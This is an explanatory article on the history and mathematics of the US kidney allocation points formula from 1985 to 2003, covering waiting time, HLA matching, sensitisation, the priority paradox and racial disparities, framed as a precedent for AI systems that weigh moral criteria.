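# The US kidney allocation formula as a precedent for AI systems that weigh moral criteria

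## What the kidney allocation system decides

The US kidney allocation system is the set of published rules that determines which patient is first offered a kidney from a deceased donor. For each kidney, a computer excludes patients who could not accept it and ranks the rest by a formula. The formula combines different kinds of considerations, including how long a patient has waited, how closely the donor and patient match, and how hard it is to find that patient any match. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the rules under federal oversight, has revised the formula several times since the late 1980s, largely because people disagreed about how much each consideration should count.

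### Kidney failure and the shortage of kidneys

Healthy kidneys clear waste and excess fluid from the blood. When they fail for good, the patient needs either a transplant or dialysis, which usually means regular sessions on a machine that filters the blood. According to the American Kidney Fund's *Kidney failure United States* (2026), 830,910 Americans are living with kidney failure, of whom 557,869 are on dialysis and 273,041 have a transplant. Dialysis can keep a person alive for years. But according to Lentine, Smith and colleagues in the official yearly statistics, *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, a transplant offers patients fit enough to have one the best prospect of long survival and is also the most cost-effective treatment.

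Far more people in the US need a kidney transplant than receive one. Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026) reports about 94,000 people waiting, and the American Kidney Fund reports 97,059; counts vary a little with the date and method. *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip* (2026), from the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the nonprofit that runs the matching computer, reports 27,573 kidney transplants in 2025. Living donors, who mostly give to someone they know, supplied 6,521 of these kidneys. The formula governs the other 21,052, which came from deceased donors. Supply may not grow, since Axios reports that the number of deceased kidney donors fell from 15,937 in 2024 to 15,274 in 2025. In 2024, surgeons also did not transplant 29.3 per cent of the kidneys recovered for that purpose.

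Lentine and colleagues followed the patients who joined the list between 2019 and 2021. After three years, 32.4 per cent had received a deceased donor's kidney and 12.9 per cent a living donor's. Another 28.2 per cent were still waiting, 6.7 per cent had died, and 19.8 per cent had left the list for other reasons, such as becoming too sick for surgery.

### From referral to offer

The formula ranks only patients whom a transplant hospital has agreed to list. A doctor or dialysis clinic refers the patient to the hospital, where a team reviews their medical history, orders tests and assesses their mental health before deciding. Hospitals set their own standards for listing. ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026) reports that a patient turned down by one hospital may get a transplant through another, and that a large study found a roughly 16-fold difference between hospitals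 in how quickly their patients receive a kidney. Even a listed patient may not receive offers, because hospitals can mark candidates as temporarily inactive. In 2024, 42 per cent of candidates were inactive at the end of the year or when they left the list.

When a donor dies, the local organ procurement organisation, one of 55 nonprofits that recover organs, enters the donor's details into the matching system. The system removes incompatible candidates and ranks the rest in a list called the match run. The National Academies' *Realizing the Promise of Equity in the Organ Transplantation System* (2022) emphasises that each match run is unique to the organ and donor. Patients therefore have no fixed place in a queue. The hospital of the first-ranked candidate generally has an hour to accept provisionally or refuse, and the next hospital has 30 minutes, according to *Organ Transplantation*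 (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

The offer goes to the hospital, which may decline it on the patient's behalf. The waiting list can also be out of date. The National Academies cite a finding that, between 2008 and 2015, some 14 to 20 per cent of transplanted deceased-donor kidneys had first been offered to at least one candidate who was already dead.

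### Who makes the rules

The country had no national system until the 1980s. The Congressional Research Service's *Organ Procurement and Transplantation* (2025) traces the change to cyclosporine, a drug that prevented rejection far better than earlier drugs and so abruptly raised demand. Congress responded with the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984. The Act banned buying organs for transplant, which ruled out price as a way of choosing recipients, and provided for the OPTN as a national matching network. UNOS won the first contract to operate the network in 1986. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), an agency of the federal health department, oversees the network.

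UNOS was the sole contractor for nearly four decades, and the same people sat on its board and the OPTN's. A 2023 law allowed HRSA to divide the work. HRSA's *Modernizing the Nation’s Organ Donation, Procurement, and Transplantation System* describes a separate OPTN board and multiple contractors, with UNOS still running the matching system in December 2025. Specialist OPTN committees develop new policies and put them out for public comment, and the board decides whether to adopt them.

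The statute gives these people a little direction. It calls for matching by "established medical criteria", with particular attention to patients whose immune systems make a match difficult (Federal Register, 1994). A 1990 amendment added the requirement to distribute organs "equitably among transplant patients", according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code.

A regulation known as the Final Rule gave fuller instructions. The health department issued it in 1998, and it took effect in March 2000, after UNOS and others in the transplant community had objected to parts of it and Congress had postponed it twice. Its section in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Allocation of organs*, lists several aims. Policies must rest on sound medical judgement and seek the best use of donated organs. They must also be designed to avoid wasted organs and futile transplants, promote patients' access to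 transplantation and make placement efficient. Rankings should run "from most to least medically urgent", with an allowance for cases where life-sustaining technology permits another approach. Dialysis is the obvious example of such technology.

The Final Rule resolves a few of the conflicts among these aims. For example, where a patient lives may count only as far as the medical and practical aims require. But the rule contains no weights, so it doesn't specify how much expected survival a policy may give up to transplant someone who has waited longer. The preamble in the Federal Register (1999) leaves the design of policies to the OPTN, while the health secretary reviews the results and can demand computer simulations of their likely effects.

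### The criteria in dispute

Three criteria have caused most of the argument. The first is *waiting time*, which in kidney policy means roughly how long the patient's kidneys have been failing, so it can include years on dialysis before any hospital listed the patient. Lentine and colleagues warn that in their own statistics they use the phrase to mean only the time since listing.

*Medical urgency*, the risk that a patient will soon die without a transplant, dominates the allocation of hearts and livers. It counts for little in kidney allocation because most patients can use dialysis instead. The OPTN (2020) gave priority for urgency only to candidates who have run out of places in the body where dialysis can reach the bloodstream, or soon will.

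*Post-transplant survival* is how long a recipient can expect to live with the new kidney. Among people who received a deceased donor's kidney between 2017 and 2019, 95.5 per cent of those aged 18 to 34 were alive five years later, compared with 69.8 per cent of those aged 65 or over. The benefit of a transplant is the difference between a patient's prospects with the new kidney and on dialysis. A young patient may also do comparatively well on dialysis, so long survival after a transplant does not necessarily mean a large benefit. Since 2014 the rules have used one score for the patient's expected survival (EPTS) and another for the expected durability of the kidney (KDPI).

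Human leukocyte antigens (HLA) are proteins on the surface of cells that the immune system uses to distinguish the body's own tissue from foreign tissue. Laboratories usually compare six of them between donor and recipient and count the mismatches. A mismatch raises the risk of rejection but does not rule out a transplant. More than three-quarters of transplants from deceased donors between 2020 and 2024 had four or more mismatches.

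Antibodies are a harder barrier. A pregnancy, a blood transfusion or an earlier transplant can leave a patient *sensitised*, meaning that they have antibodies against particular HLA proteins. A kidney that carries those proteins is likely to fail. The usual measure of sensitisation is calculated panel reactive antibody (CPRA), which the OPTN (2024) defines as the percentage of deceased donors expected to carry at least one antigen unacceptable for that candidate. At a CPRA of 98 per cent, about two deceased donors in a hundred remain possible.

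The same laboratory tests for HLA matching and sensitisation, but the formula counts them for different reasons. It gives credit for a close match because the kidney will probably last in that patient. It gives extra credit for sensitisation to compensate the patient for biological bad luck. Davis and Wolitz class this as a concern for equity in *The Ethics of Organ Allocation*, a staff paper for the President's Council on Bioethics. In their account, every criterion rests on an ethical principle and carries a moral weight.

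### Points, exchange rates and categories

A points system makes those weights explicit. It gives candidate *i* a rating *r* on each of *n* criteria, multiplies each rating by a weight *w*, and adds up the results:

score(*i*) = *w*₁*r*₁(*i*) + *w*₂*r*₂(*i*) + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ(*i*)

US kidney allocation has scored candidates by adding up points since a Pittsburgh scheme of 1986. When the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) rewrote its geographic rules, its kidney policy still defined a candidate's score as the total of the points in its tables. Some ratings, such as waiting time, depend only on the candidate. Others, such as HLA matching, also depend on the donor, so the computer must recalculate the scores for every match run.

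Under the table that took effect in December 2014, candidates received one point for each year of waiting. They also received two points if they had no mismatch with the donor in HLA-DR, one group of the HLA proteins, or one point if they had a single mismatch. Suppose Anna has waited three years and has no HLA-DR mismatch, while Ben has waited four and a half years and has two mismatches. Anna scores 5 and Ben 4.5, so Anna ranks higher. They would tie if Ben had waited five years, so avoiding two mismatches is worth two years of waiting. Past living donors received four points, which on points alone equals four years of waiting.

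These are exchange rates, set by the ratios of the weights. If one more unit of criterion 1 adds *w*₁ points, it makes up for a shortfall of *w*₁/*w*₂ units on criterion 2. Multiplying every weight by ten leaves the ratios, and so the rankings, unchanged. Medical evidence can inform the rate, for example by showing how many extra years a kidney lasts when the match is good, but deciding how many years of Ben's waiting those extra years should outweigh takes a moral judgement. The points the committee chose imply an answer, whether or not the committee ever discussed the question in those terms.

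Weights are easy to misread because their size depends on the units. If waiting time were measured in months instead of years, its weight would fall to one-twelfth of a point and nothing else would change. A criterion's practical influence also depends on how widely candidates differ on it. HLA-DR matching could separate two candidates by at most two points, while long waits could separate them by five or ten.

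Adding up points also involves a moral assumption. In a plain sum, the tenth year of waiting counts as much as the first, and a good match counts as much for a child as for a pensioner. Anyone who disagrees has to make the scale for a factor nonlinear or add a separate entry for a combination of factors. The 2014 table did both. Points for sensitisation rose steeply, to about 202 for candidates who were compatible with almost no donors, and children aged ten or under received four extra points only when the kidney was a full match.

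A bonus worth 202 years of waiting works almost like absolute priority, because no candidate can wait that long. A *category* makes absolute priority explicit. The computer sorts candidates by category first and compares scores only within each category, so no number of points can move a candidate into a higher one. Geography long worked this way. Davis and Wolitz describe a list that ranked local candidates ahead of regional ones and regional ahead of national, except that a patient thousands of miles away with no HLA mismatches could come ahead of local candidates.

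The argument for categories is that some claims perhaps should not be traded off against others at all. A plausible example is the claim of a patient about to lose access to dialysis. The drawback is that two nearly identical patients may fall on opposite sides of a category boundary, and then the small difference between them outweighs everything else about them. The Final Rule touches on this problem by requiring any policy that uses categories to have enough of them to separate patients whose urgency differs substantially.

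### Three things a model could learn

A committee can set the numbers in such a formula by hand, or analysts can fit them to data, which makes the formula a learned model. The data then determine what the model represents.

A model of *outcomes* estimates what will happen to a patient, such as the chance of being alive five years after a transplant. These estimates serve as ratings, and later events can show whether they were good. But nobody can observe how much longer a recipient lived because of the transplant, since that depends on how long they would have lived on dialysis. Even with perfect forecasts, people would still have to decide how much weight to give survival.

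A model fitted to *past decisions* predicts what doctors and institutions do, such as whom a hospital lists and which kidneys a surgeon accepts. It is judged by how well it matches existing practice, including practice that varies 16-fold between hospitals for reasons that may have little to do with patients. Records of who received kidneys also reflect the formula in force at the time, so a model trained on them would partly reproduce the old weights.

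To estimate the weights from *people's moral judgements*, researchers typically describe two hypothetical patients and ask who should get the kidney. If a person's judgements fit the additive form, choosing Anna over Ben shows that they value two avoided mismatches more than a year and a half of waiting. With enough such choices, researchers can estimate the exchange rates closely. Of the three methods, only this one tries to measure the moral weights directly. However, respondents disagree with one another, and no later event can refute an estimate in the way that a death can refute a survival forecast. Somebody still has to decide whether to ask patients, doctors or the general public, and how to combine their answers.

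## The first points formula, 1985 to 1989

Americans argued about who should get scarce kidney treatment well before anyone wrote a formula. In the early 1960s the scarce treatment was dialysis. Futility Closet's *The Seattle God Committee* (2011) describes a programme at Seattle's Swedish Hospital that had room for 17 outpatients in 1962. A committee of seven chose the patients. Its members were a minister, a lawyer, a housewife, a labour leader, a state official, a banker and a surgeon. They considered each candidate's employment, dependent children, education, achievements, personality and family. They worked anonymously and without pay, according to University of Washington Magazine's *UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole*. A November 1962 article in *Life* magazine, reproduced by the online nephrology journal club NephJC, made the committee famous and put the odds of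 selection at about one in 50.

In 1972 Congress extended Medicare to most people with kidney failure, which paid for enough dialysis to make such committees unnecessary. Funding could not end the shortage of donated kidneys, so somebody still had to choose among transplant candidates. In the mid-1980s a federal task force rejected selection by sex, race or economic class, as Starzl, Shapiro and Teperman recount in *The Point System for Organ Distribution*. It also urged caution about using age, lifestyle and social support, which could amount to judging a patient's social worth.

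Before 1987, each local transplant programme could set its own policy for choosing recipients, according to Ayres, Dooley and Gaston (1993) in *Unequal Racial Access to Kidney Transplantation*. Surgeons and transplant coordinators chose patients under that policy, and some centres also voluntarily agreed to share kidneys. In Pittsburgh, staff often chose at odd hours and relied on a coordinator's "often faulty memory" or on incomplete tables, as Starzl, Hakala and colleagues (1987) admit in *A Multifactorial System for Equitable Selection of Cadaver Kidney Recipients*. Thomas Starzl, the surgeon who led the Pittsburgh programme, also suspected that this kind of selection was unfair. He and his co-authors later cited records from the University of Minnesota and the Mayo Clinic that showed a bias against older, female and black patients. A defender of the Minnesota approach replied that it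 made the best use of the kidneys.

### The Pittsburgh formula

Starzl's group devised its points system in the autumn of 1985 and began using it on 1 January 1986. Staff first narrowed the list of candidates for each kidney. With rare exceptions, a candidate had to have the donor's blood group. Candidates also had to be a suitable size, so the hospital listed its smallest patients, mostly young children, separately. They also needed a negative crossmatch, meaning that a laboratory test found no antibodies in their blood that would attack the donor's cells.

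The remaining candidates could earn points on five criteria:

- *Waiting time*, up to 10 points. The computer ranked everyone in the blood group by date of referral. In a group of 75, the person who had waited longest received 10 points, the person ranked 60th from the bottom received 8, and the newest received 0.13.
- *HLA matching*, 2 points for each of the six antigens that matched the donor's, up to 12.
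- *Sensitisation*, 1 point for every 10 percentage points of panel reactive antibody (PRA), up to 10. The laboratory measured PRA by testing the candidate's blood against cells from 60 volunteers.
- *Medical urgency*, up to 10 points, usually for patients with no access site left for dialysis.
- *Logistics*, up to 6 points, for candidates who could have the operation quickly. These points were available only for kidneys offered more than 24 hours after removal.

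Written as a sum, the rule was:

score = 10 × (*r*/*n*) + 2*m* + PRA/10 + *u* + *l*

Here *n* is the number of people in the group, *r* is the candidate's rank, counting up from the newest, *m* is the number of matched antigens, and *u* and *l* are the points for urgency and logistics.

One matched antigen was therefore worth 20 percentage points of PRA, or one-fifth of the queue, which was 15 places in a group of 75. It was not worth a fixed number of months of waiting, because the gap in waiting time between two candidates 15 places apart depended on who else had joined the list and when.

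Starzl and colleagues called the weights a compromise in which tissue matching mattered but did not dominate. They argued that choosing recipients by match alone would waste kidneys, and that the hours spent on a national search and transport might cancel the benefit of a better match. It would also create a genetic bias, since patients with common antigens would find a kidney quickly while those with unusual ones might never find one. A perfect match earned 12 points and the longest wait earned 10, but perfect matches were so rare that this difference seldom mattered. Recipients in 1986 matched on an average of 1.4 antigens, which earned them 2.8 points.

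The formula gave points for sensitisation because highly sensitised patients seldom have a negative crossmatch, and the designers feared that the computer would pass such a patient over on the one occasion when a usable kidney appeared. Nine or ten points made that unlikely. These patients also tended to get points for their wait, which was usually long, and for antigen matching, since a negative crossmatch in someone with so many antibodies often meant that the donor's antigens resembled their own.

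### Five patients and two kidneys

The Pittsburgh paper uses an invented case to show how the sum worked. Two kidneys from a donor with blood group B become available, and five candidates have negative crossmatches. The kidneys have been in storage for only 14 hours, so nobody receives points for logistics.

| Patient | Waiting time | HLA matching | Sensitisation | Urgency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
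| A | 5/5 × 10 = 10 | 2 antigens = 4 | 10% = 1 | 0 | 15 |
| B | 4/5 × 10 = 8 | 2 antigens = 4 | 20% = 2 | 0 | 14 |
| C | 3/5 × 10 = 6 | 0 antigens = 0 | 0% = 0 | 5 | 11 |
| D | 2/5 × 10 = 4 | 3 antigens = 6 | 30% = 3 | 0 | 13 |
| E | 1/5 × 10 = 2 | 6 antigens = 12 | 90% = 9 | 0 | 23 |

E, the newest patient, comes first by a wide margin because of a perfect match and a very high PRA. The second kidney goes to A, who has a mediocre match but has waited longest. C comes last despite being the only one in medical trouble. The blood vessel that surgeons prepared for C's dialysis keeps clotting.

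The result depends heavily on the weights. Without the points for matching, A, C and E would tie on 11. The result also depends on the judgement about urgency. C received 5 of the 10 available points, and if the doctor had awarded all 10, C would have had 16 points and received the second kidney instead of A. The urgency entry was a doctor's estimate for which the published formula set no scale, while the other large entries in the table came from a date or a laboratory result.

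### The first two years

Surgeons in Pittsburgh transplanted 270 kidneys from deceased donors in 1986. Seven went to patients who were also receiving a liver or a heart, and ten came from elsewhere under sharing agreements, already assigned to a recipient. Of the other 253 kidneys, all but six went to the candidate with the most points. Doctors awarded urgency points only three times.

Surgeons did not have to follow the computer's ranking. Markus, Hakala and colleagues wrote in *Kidney Transplantation in Pittsburgh* that the scores "do not mandate, but facilitate" the surgeon's decision. A surgeon who departed from the ranking had to send an explanation to the director of the local procurement foundation and to a community oversight committee. The system ran on a desktop computer with a 30-megabyte hard disk, and coordinators could connect to it at night by laptop over a telephone line.

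Surgeons made six such exceptions in 1986 and passed over five patients. Four of the five cases depended on the candidate's age, which the formula did not consider. For a man of 63, the surgeon cited the age difference between him and the donor. Two patients in their fifties lost their turn because the donated organ was flawed and connecting it required an artery from a younger recipient. A man of 60 was "too old", and he also had a previous transplant and a high PRA. The formula gave him points for the high PRA because he might not get another chance, but the surgeon counted it against him because the kidney might fail. The fifth patient, a woman of 22, had a suspected hernia that nobody could confirm, and she received a kidney the same day. The others waited between one and eight weeks.

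The reviewers accepted every explanation. Starzl and colleagues suggested that having to explain exceptions may have changed how surgeons behaved, since all the reported exceptions were in the first half of the year. But their table dates two of them to July, so the period without exceptions was five months. Both July cases had the same explanation and may have involved a single donor. The suggestion is plausible, but six exceptions at one hospital are very little evidence for it.

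The group also credited the formula with shortening the queues. During the year, the lists of unsensitised patients with blood groups A and AB disappeared, and waits for groups O and B fell sharply. But Pittsburgh obtained 158 of its 270 kidneys from other procurement organisations, often after attempts to place them elsewhere had failed. That supply probably did more to shorten the queues than the formula, which could not itself increase the number of kidneys.

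It is also hard to tell whether the formula made selection fairer. From January 1986 to June 1988, black patients received 14.2 per cent of the kidneys, somewhat more than their share of the population in and around Pittsburgh. But kidney failure was nearly four times as common among black Americans as among white Americans, according to Ayres and colleagues, so black patients' share of the waiting list would have been a better comparison. Foreign patients' treatment did not depend on points. Pittsburgh had previously given them only leftover or flawed kidneys. An ethics committee found this double standard untenable, and in 1985 the hospital replaced it with a quota that allowed them at most 5 per cent of the kidneys for which Americans were also competing.

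The main medical objection was that the formula sent kidneys to people in whom they would not last. Critics wanted to favour the "best" recipients, meaning young, healthy patients with few antibodies. Shapiro, Tzakis and colleagues (1989), in *Cadaveric Renal Transplantation under the American Organ Allocation System*, followed 450 transplants from the first two years. They estimated that 72 per cent of the kidneys were working after one year and 64 per cent after two. They conceded that in 1981, when Pittsburgh's patients were younger and had fewer other diseases, nearly 90 per cent of first transplants there were working after one year.

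Shapiro and colleagues replied that better drugs could recover much of the loss. Among patients who began on three anti-rejection drugs in 1987, projected one-year kidney survival was 86 per cent, compared with 69 per cent on two drugs. That is good evidence for the third drug, but it doesn't answer the critics, because a hospital that selected healthier patients could have used the same drugs. Shapiro and colleagues also argued that even if equal access wasted some kidneys, the loss would be too small to justify choosing patients for the sake of survival statistics. This is a moral claim about how much survival to give up for access, and the critics disagreed with it.

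The follow-up also cast some doubt on the formula's largest weight, which was for antigen matching. Of the 18 kidneys with four or more matched antigens, 11 were still working, nearly the same proportion as the 53 of 90 with none. Eighteen kidneys are too few to rule out a benefit from matching, and larger registries reported one.

### How a hospital's rule became national policy

UNOS, the contractor for the new national network, had to submit an allocation plan by May 1987 to the federal agency that ran Medicare. Its committees could not agree on one as the deadline approached. Pittsburgh had a working formula with encouraging results, and the UNOS board accepted it for national use from 1 November 1987.

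The board kept Pittsburgh's weights. Starzl and colleagues wrote in 1989 that it accepted the plan "without change", and the maximum points that Ayres and colleagues list for the national system are the same as Pittsburgh's: 10 for waiting, 12 for matching, 10 for sensitisation, 10 for urgency and 6 for logistics. Pittsburgh had used the points to rank the patients of a single programme, while the national policy applied them within geographic categories, first local, then regional, then national, with an exception for perfect six-antigen matches.

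Under a 1986 law, a hospital with a transplant programme had to follow UNOS rules or lose all its Medicare and Medicaid payments, including those for non-transplant patients. This made a formula that one hospital had tested for less than two years nearly compulsory across the country.

Regions and local programmes asked for their own variations on the formula before the national trial had begun, and UNOS accepted most of them. Starzl and his co-authors complained that the result was too fragmented for anyone to work out whether a given criterion helped patients or kidneys survive. They wrote that the points system had become "a battleground for vested interests" instead of settling the disputes.

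The points for waiting had at least one unintended effect. They put children at a disadvantage, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Kidney Failure and the Federal Government* (1991). In 1989 the UNOS board asked how many extra points would get children under ten a transplant within a year, and children under five within six months. The board started with the result it wanted and asked for the weights that would produce it, which reversed the usual order of work.

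### The priority paradox

The economist Peyton Young found a logical fault in how the formula counted waiting time. A mathematics textbook published by Macmillan explains it with a version of the five-patient case that leaves out urgency and raises D's PRA from 30 to 60 per cent, which gives D three more points. E still leads with 23 points, but D now has 16 and A has 15. If both kidneys arrive together, they go to E and D.

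Suppose instead that the second kidney is slightly delayed. E receives the first one and leaves the list, and the computer recalculates the scores of the four who remain.

| Patient | Matching and sensitisation | Waiting, five listed | Total | Waiting, four listed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 14 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 12 | 4 | 16 | 2.5 | 14.5 |
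| E | 21 | 2 | 23 | – | – |

The second kidney now goes to A, by 15 points to 14.5. Nothing about A or D that affects the comparison has changed, including their waiting times. D has lost the kidney because E is no longer on the list.

This happens because the formula measured waiting time by rank. A is three places above D in both lists, but that lead is worth 6 points in a list of five and 7.5 in a list of four. D's 7-point advantage on matching and sensitisation outweighs the first lead but not the second. Voting theorists would call this a failure of *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that the order of two options should not depend on whether a third is available.

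The reversal happens only when the scores are fairly close. With D's original PRA of 30 per cent, A leads D by 15 to 13 before E leaves and by 15 to 11.5 afterwards. A reversal is also less likely on a long list. In a group of 75, one departure changes the gap between any two candidates by less than 0.14 of a point, so only near-ties can flip. But the formula ranked patients within blood groups, and a local list for a rare group could be short.

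Ranking had a second drawback that affected every list. Points depended on who had waited longer, but not on how much longer. In the example, A had waited five months, B four and a half, C four, and D two. A received 2 more points than B for waiting an extra half-month, and C received 2 more than D for waiting an extra two months.

Giving a fixed number of points for each month or year waited removes both faults. A candidate's points for waiting then depend only on their own listing date, so another person joining or leaving the list cannot change the gap between two others. At 2 points a month, A would have 10 points for waiting and D would have 4, as in the original list of five. D would lead A by 16 to 15 whether or not E was still on the list, and B would get 1 point more than C, instead of 2, for waiting half a month longer.

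The change forces a committee to decide how many months of waiting should outweigh an antigen, a decision it could avoid when it used ranks. The Pittsburgh formula capped waiting at 10 points, however long the queues became. Points per month have no cap, so the same rate gives waiting more influence as queues grow. At 2 points a month, six months of waiting would equal a perfect match, and a patient who had waited five years would have 120 points, more than twice the 48 available in total under the Pittsburgh formula.

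UNOS partly addressed the problem in February 1989, when its board changed the weights to favour matching. According to Ayres and colleagues, the new table gave at most one point for a candidate's relative position in the queue, plus half a point for each year on the list after the first. The paradox could still occur, but only between candidates whose scores differed by a small fraction of a point.

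## Waiting time overtakes tissue matching, 1989 to 2003

In the points table of February 1989, HLA matching accounted for 10 of about 17 points, according to Ayres and colleagues. Laboratories compared three groups of HLA proteins, called A, B and DR. A candidate with no mismatches in B or DR received 7 points, and one with three of the four possible mismatches received 1. Waiting earned half a point a year, so those 7 points were worth 14 years of waiting. A newly listed patient with one match could rank ahead of a patient with none who had waited almost two years.

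Perfect matches still bypassed this local ranking. The 1989 table replaced Pittsburgh's sliding scale for sensitisation with a threshold. Candidates with a PRA of 80 per cent or more received 4 points, and all others received none.

Between 1989 and 2003, UNOS reversed its priorities in kidney allocation, so that waiting time counted more than tissue matching. *Kidney, Pancreas and Liver Allocation and Distribution in the United States* (Smith, Biggins and colleagues, 2012) gives the dates of the main changes.

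| | February 1989 | August 1995 | May 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each year of waiting after the first | 0.5 points | 1 point | 1 point |
| PRA of 80 per cent or more | 4 points | 4 points | 4 points |
| Years of waiting equal to those 4 points | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| HLA groups that earned points | A, B, DR | B, DR | DR |

After 2003, the best possible local match earned 2 points, equivalent to two years of waiting, down from 14 years. The 1995 revision also halved the number of years of waiting that sensitisation was equivalent to, although it still earned 4 points.

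Waiting time gained further influence as the list grew, because its points had no cap. The list grew from about 18,000 people in 1990 to 95,459 in March 2013. Waiting time became the dominant factor, according to *The Kidney Allocation System* by Friedewald, Samana and colleagues.

### How matching lengthened black patients' waits

In 1988, black Americans made up 33.5 per cent of dialysis patients but received 22.3 per cent of the kidneys from deceased donors. Black patients waited an average of 13.9 months for a first transplant, compared with 7.6 months for white patients. Ayres and his co-authors, another law professor and a kidney specialist, argued that the points for tissue matching were partly responsible.

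Their argument begins with a survey by 83 laboratories, which found 22 HLA antigens whose frequency differed significantly between black and white people. A1, for example, appeared in 23.4 per cent of white people and 9.8 per cent of black people, and A23 in 5.6 and 22.3 per cent respectively. Particular antigens also tend to occur together, so a patient who doesn't match a donor in one group of antigens is more likely not to match in the others. Since white donors supplied almost 90 per cent of kidneys, a rule that rewarded matching favoured white patients without mentioning race.

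An Illinois study compared 352 donated kidneys with the 604 patients on a local waiting list. Black patients made up 39.9 per cent of the list but only 16.2 per cent of the pairings with four or more matched antigens. The disparity was even greater under the national rule for sharing perfectly matched kidneys, where two of the first 123 transplants went to black patients.

Some doctors thought the remedy was for more black families to donate. Ayres and colleagues calculated that black donation would have to rise to five times its existing rate, because kidney failure was much more common among black Americans. Dooley and Gaston's *Stumbling Toward Equity* (1998) added evidence from a registry of 1.6 million potential bone marrow donors, most of them white. In that registry, 77 per cent of white patients and 18 per cent of black patients could expect to find a match. Even if every donor had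 been black, only 61 per cent of black patients would have found a match, because HLA types vary more among black Americans.

The points for matching caused only part of the disparity. Black patients were also more likely to be sensitised and to have blood group B. A separate rule reserved nearly all group O kidneys for group O patients, so group B patients had to wait for the small supply of group B kidneys.

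The best evidence on the effect of the weights comes from Illinois, where the regional organ bank was allowed to give more points for waiting and none for poor matches. Black patients made up 42 per cent of the waiting list. They made up 37 per cent of the top-ranked candidates under the national formula and 41 per cent under the Illinois formula. When the donor was not black, the figures were 33 and 39 per cent. New weights could therefore remove much of the disparity among patients already on the list, but they could not help patients who had never been listed.

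### How much matching was worth

Defenders of matching replied that it made transplanted kidneys last longer, and they had good evidence for perfect matches. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) followed 504 perfectly matched kidneys and, where possible, the other kidney from the same donor, which usually went to a less well matched patient. After one year, 87.2 per cent of the perfectly matched kidneys were working, compared with 75.8 per cent of the others. Differences in donor quality cannot explain this gap, because both kidneys in each pair came from the same donor.

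The evidence for partial matching was much weaker. One national analysis found that kidneys lasted longer only if there were no mismatches in HLA-A or HLA-B. Several studies found no benefit for black recipients, perhaps because the tests of the time identified their antigens less reliably. Yet partial matches earned most of the matching points in local rankings.

Better drugs further weakened the case for tissue matching. In 1987, doctors at the University of Alabama added a fourth anti-rejection drug. The share of black patients' transplanted kidneys still working after a year rose from 54 to 76 per cent, while the share for white patients stayed at about 74 per cent. Matching no longer made a difference for black patients and made very little for white patients. This comparison of two treatments at one hospital could not show that matching had stopped mattering everywhere, but it suggested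 that drugs could achieve much of what matching was supposed to, without making anyone wait longer.

A UCLA group wanted more matching and proposed a single national list that would give every kidney to the best-matched patient, which it estimated would save the government $6.5 million a year. Ayres and colleagues responded by applying the same accounting to race. They calculated that giving every kidney to white patients would save $10.6 million a year, because kidneys failed sooner on average in black recipients. Almost nobody would accept that policy, so savings and graft survival could not justify an allocation rule by themselves. Defenders of matching therefore had to explain why its benefits outweighed its effect on access.

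UNOS had already given up some transplant survival for fairness. It gave sensitised patients extra points even though their transplants failed more often, and many had been sensitised by an earlier transplant. Ayres and colleagues called it selective indifference to help these patients while ignoring black patients, who were also hard to match through no fault of their own.

Their own proposal kept national sharing of perfect matches and gave 7 points for a single mismatch, but nothing for two or more. It doubled the points for each year of waiting. It also gave 4 points to patients with rare antigens, defined as those with less than a 10 per cent chance of qualifying for a matching preference. Without those 4 points, black patients would still have had to wait longer than white patients to make up for poor matches.

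In 1995 UNOS doubled the points for waiting and reduced the importance of partial matches, but it did not adopt points for rare antigens, which the legal scholar Richard Epstein had criticised as a racial preference presented as a neutral rule. Dooley and Gaston replied that the existing rule was also neutral in form, yet produced unequal access with little medical benefit. They added that it was efficient to give a hard-to-match patient a kidney that matched nobody else well.

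### The end of HLA-B points

The 1995 revision slightly increased black patients' share of kidneys, and graft survival continued to improve, according to Dooley and Gaston. But black patients still made up 35 per cent of the waiting list and received 22 per cent of the kidneys. Gaston complained in 2000 that white Americans still received a disproportionate share, Scientific American reported in *Racial Gap in Kidney Transplants Persists*.

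UNOS then asked researchers led by the San Francisco surgeon John Roberts to estimate what would happen if it dropped the points for HLA-B. UNOS's kidney committee received the results privately before publication, according to California Healthline's *Revision to Organ Donor Match Criteria Allows More African Americans To Receive*. The team modeled how antigen profiles affected the chance of a transplant, using records of patients listed in the mid-1990s, and used a second model to estimate how mismatches affected graft failure.

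They predicted that white patients would receive 166 fewer transplants a year, a fall of 4 per cent, and that transplants among nonwhite patients would rise by 6.3 per cent. They also predicted a relative increase of 2 per cent in the rate of graft loss, so about 102 kidneys would fail for every 100 that would have failed otherwise. A UNOS spokesman told HealthDay that the change helped minority patients without taking too much access away from others, a claim that depended on a moral judgement about whether 166 fewer transplants a year was too great a loss.

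UNOS ended the points for HLA-B matching on 7 May 2003. Valarie Ashby and colleagues at the University of Michigan later compared the six years before and after the change. Transplants from deceased donors rose by 40 per cent among minority patients, 8 per cent among white patients and 23 per cent overall (Medical Xpress, 2011). The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the rule, because the supply of kidneys also changed and the makeup of the waiting list may have changed too.

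Researchers at Johns Hopkins Hospital found that the gap in transplant rates between black and white patients narrowed by 23 per cent in relative terms, according to The Hospitalist. Between 2006 and 2009, black patients still received transplants at a rate 19 per cent lower than white patients did. The researchers could not identify what caused the remaining gap.

Smith and colleagues report that the change had no adverse effect on graft survival. The predicted 2 per cent rise in graft loss may still have occurred, because such a small rise would be hard to detect while treatment was improving. *Balancing Equity and Human Leukocyte Antigen Matching in Deceased Donor Kidney Allocation* (Mankowski 2024) still associates closer matching with longer graft survival.

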